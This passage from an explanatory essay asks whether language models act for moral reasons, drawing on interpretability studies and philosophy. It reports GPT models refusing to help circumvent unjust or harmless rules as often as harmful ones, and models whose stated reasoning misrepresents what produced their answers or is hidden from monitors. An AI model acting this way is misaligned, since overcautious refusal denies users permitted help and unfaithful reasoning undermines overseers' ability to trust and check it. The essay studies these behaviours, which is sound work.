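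But none of these results shows which considerations a model acts on. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them). A person can have either without the other. Most of his group's work so far measures analytical competence.

One of its studies comes closer to the second. The researchers asked models to help users get around rules. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and breaking them would have harmed nobody. In other cases, a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. xAI's Grok tended to help in both, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart. If a model refuses equally often whether or not a rule deserves respect, the rule's merits aren't causing the refusals, no matter how well the model can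 discuss them.

Lazar's group also tested whether models' preferences were consistent. The researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, each better than the last. Successive versions of a statement about a vaccination programme, for example, might mention more children. Models ranked the versions correctly about 97% of the time. The researchers then made the models choose between each version and various unrelated statements. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one, but the best models scored only 70 to 80% for this kind of consistency, so they often failed to favour versions they could identify as better. These choices were artificial, as Lazar says, and may not predict what a model would do in practice.

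*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that models mostly argue at the highest stages of moral development. It also compared their arguments with their choices in six classic dilemmas. The two broadly matched in most models, but some models used high-stage arguments to defend choices typical of a lower stage. For example, a model might argue that a life is worth more than property, then advise a man not to steal the drug that would save his wife because stealing is illegal. The mismatch was greatest in three mid-sized models and smallest in two large ones trained to reason at length.

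*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* calls this mismatch "moral decoupling" and treats it as evidence for a wider hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism", which holds that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it. The mismatches are good evidence that the stated justification didn't produce the choice, or at least that something else outweighed it. The high stages are weaker evidence of ventriloquism. The researchers expected models that really reasoned morally to improve with size, as children do with age, and to vary between dilemmas, as people do. But it isn't obvious that a machine should develop like a child, and a moral philosopher might also argue from principle about all six dilemmas.

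A justification that matches the choice doesn't prove much either, since a model can make one up afterwards, as people do. Earlier studies cited in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that models' written reasoning often misrepresents what led to the answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

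### Looking inside the model

A model's account of its reasons may be wrong or missing, but researchers can also look for those reasons in its internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* does this for five values that some psychologists regard as the foundations of human morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study covered 14 open models, seven that had completed only their first stage of training on text and the same seven after further training as assistants.

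As a model reads a scenario, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over scenarios about care, averaged them again over contrasting scenarios, and subtracted:

v = (average h for care) − (average h for the contrasting scenarios).

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible lists. The further a new text moves the model's activity along v, the more strongly the model seems to represent the text as being about care.

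The researchers then checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral topic. In all seven text-trained models, all five directions separated the posts better than chance, though sometimes only slightly. Further training strengthened some directions and weakened others, but the models already had them. So the models learned these distinctions by predicting text, before any rater had rewarded a moral answer.

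A direction could still be idle, like a gauge that nobody reads. To test this, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values:

new h = h + αv.

The model rated care as more important when α was positive and less important when it was negative. The ratings changed roughly in proportion to α in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and value. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into simpler components. In one model, the components for care included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. Pushing on just ten components usually changed the answers more than pushing along the whole direction.

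This is better evidence than a checklist because it shows that a model's moral representations can affect what it says. It doesn't show that they produce its ordinary answers, since manipulating a representation could change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that representation. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to block the representation and see whether the answer changes.

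Suppose the phone company's engineers could find two states in their assistant, one that registers when silence would mislead a customer and another that registers what raters would like. They could block each in turn and see whether the assistant still mentions the cheaper plan:

| | With the "misleading" state blocked | With the "approval" state blocked |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Says nothing | Mentions the plan |
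| System B | Mentions the plan | Says nothing |
| A system for which either state is enough | Mentions the plan | Mentions the plan |

The third system has two sufficient reasons, like a clerk who is honest and also wants to please her manager, so the engineers would have to block both states to recognise it. They would also need to check that they hadn't broken the assistant, since a damaged one might stay silent for no reason. *Tracing Moral Foundations* reports a check of this kind, in which modest pushes left the models' scores on a general knowledge test largely intact.

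This experiment would show the company what it wants to know about Systems A and B, but only if its engineers have labelled the states correctly. They call a direction "care" because it separates texts that people have sorted under that heading from other texts. The direction might partly track words about injuries, in which case it would also respond to a first-aid manual. Neuroscientists have a similar problem, and they usually link a pattern of brain activity to pleasure by asking people in a scanner what they felt. Engineers can question a model too, but its answer is another output, produced for reasons they can't see. They can only test the label on further cases, such as texts about injuries where nobody was wronged, or about wrongs like a broken promise that cause no injury.

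The experiment changed how important a model said care was on a questionnaire, but models don't always do what they say is right, so the result may not apply to how they act. The models tested had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and moral concepts may be harder to find in larger ones.

### Whether it cares

Suppose the engineers overcome all these problems and establish that their assistant mentions the cheaper plan because silence would mislead the customer, and that neither approval nor the day of the week affects its choice. The feature that causes the choice is then also the one that makes it right. By Markovits's standard, the assistant comes close to acting for a moral reason, provided that it acts at all.

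Someone could still doubt that the assistant cares about the customer, and whether the engineers can settle the question depends on what caring is. A functionalist like Semler would treat caring as a further role that the engineers could look for. Someone who cares about a customer notices her problems without being asked, keeps trying when it is inconvenient, and tries another approach when the first isn't helping. Engineers could test for each of these behaviors and for the states that produce them. But Véliz thinks that nothing can value a person unless it can feel, and a complete map of causes inside the assistant wouldn't show whether it feels anything. The engineers would also need a theory of which physical processes come with feelings, and philosophers and scientists don't agree on one. We can attribute feelings to the clerk without such a theory because she is built like us.

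The map also wouldn't show that the assistant's reasons are its own. An engineer who can push a model towards care while it answers a questionnaire, as in the steering experiment, might find a way to make the change permanent. The model would then contain a state that registered people's suffering and affected its answers, and someone who examined only the finished model might be unable to tell it from one that had acquired the same state in training. The altered model would be in much the same position as Beth after the brainwashing. The developer's records would show which model was which, but Mele would still disagree with Yoshizawa and Kanai about how much the difference matters.
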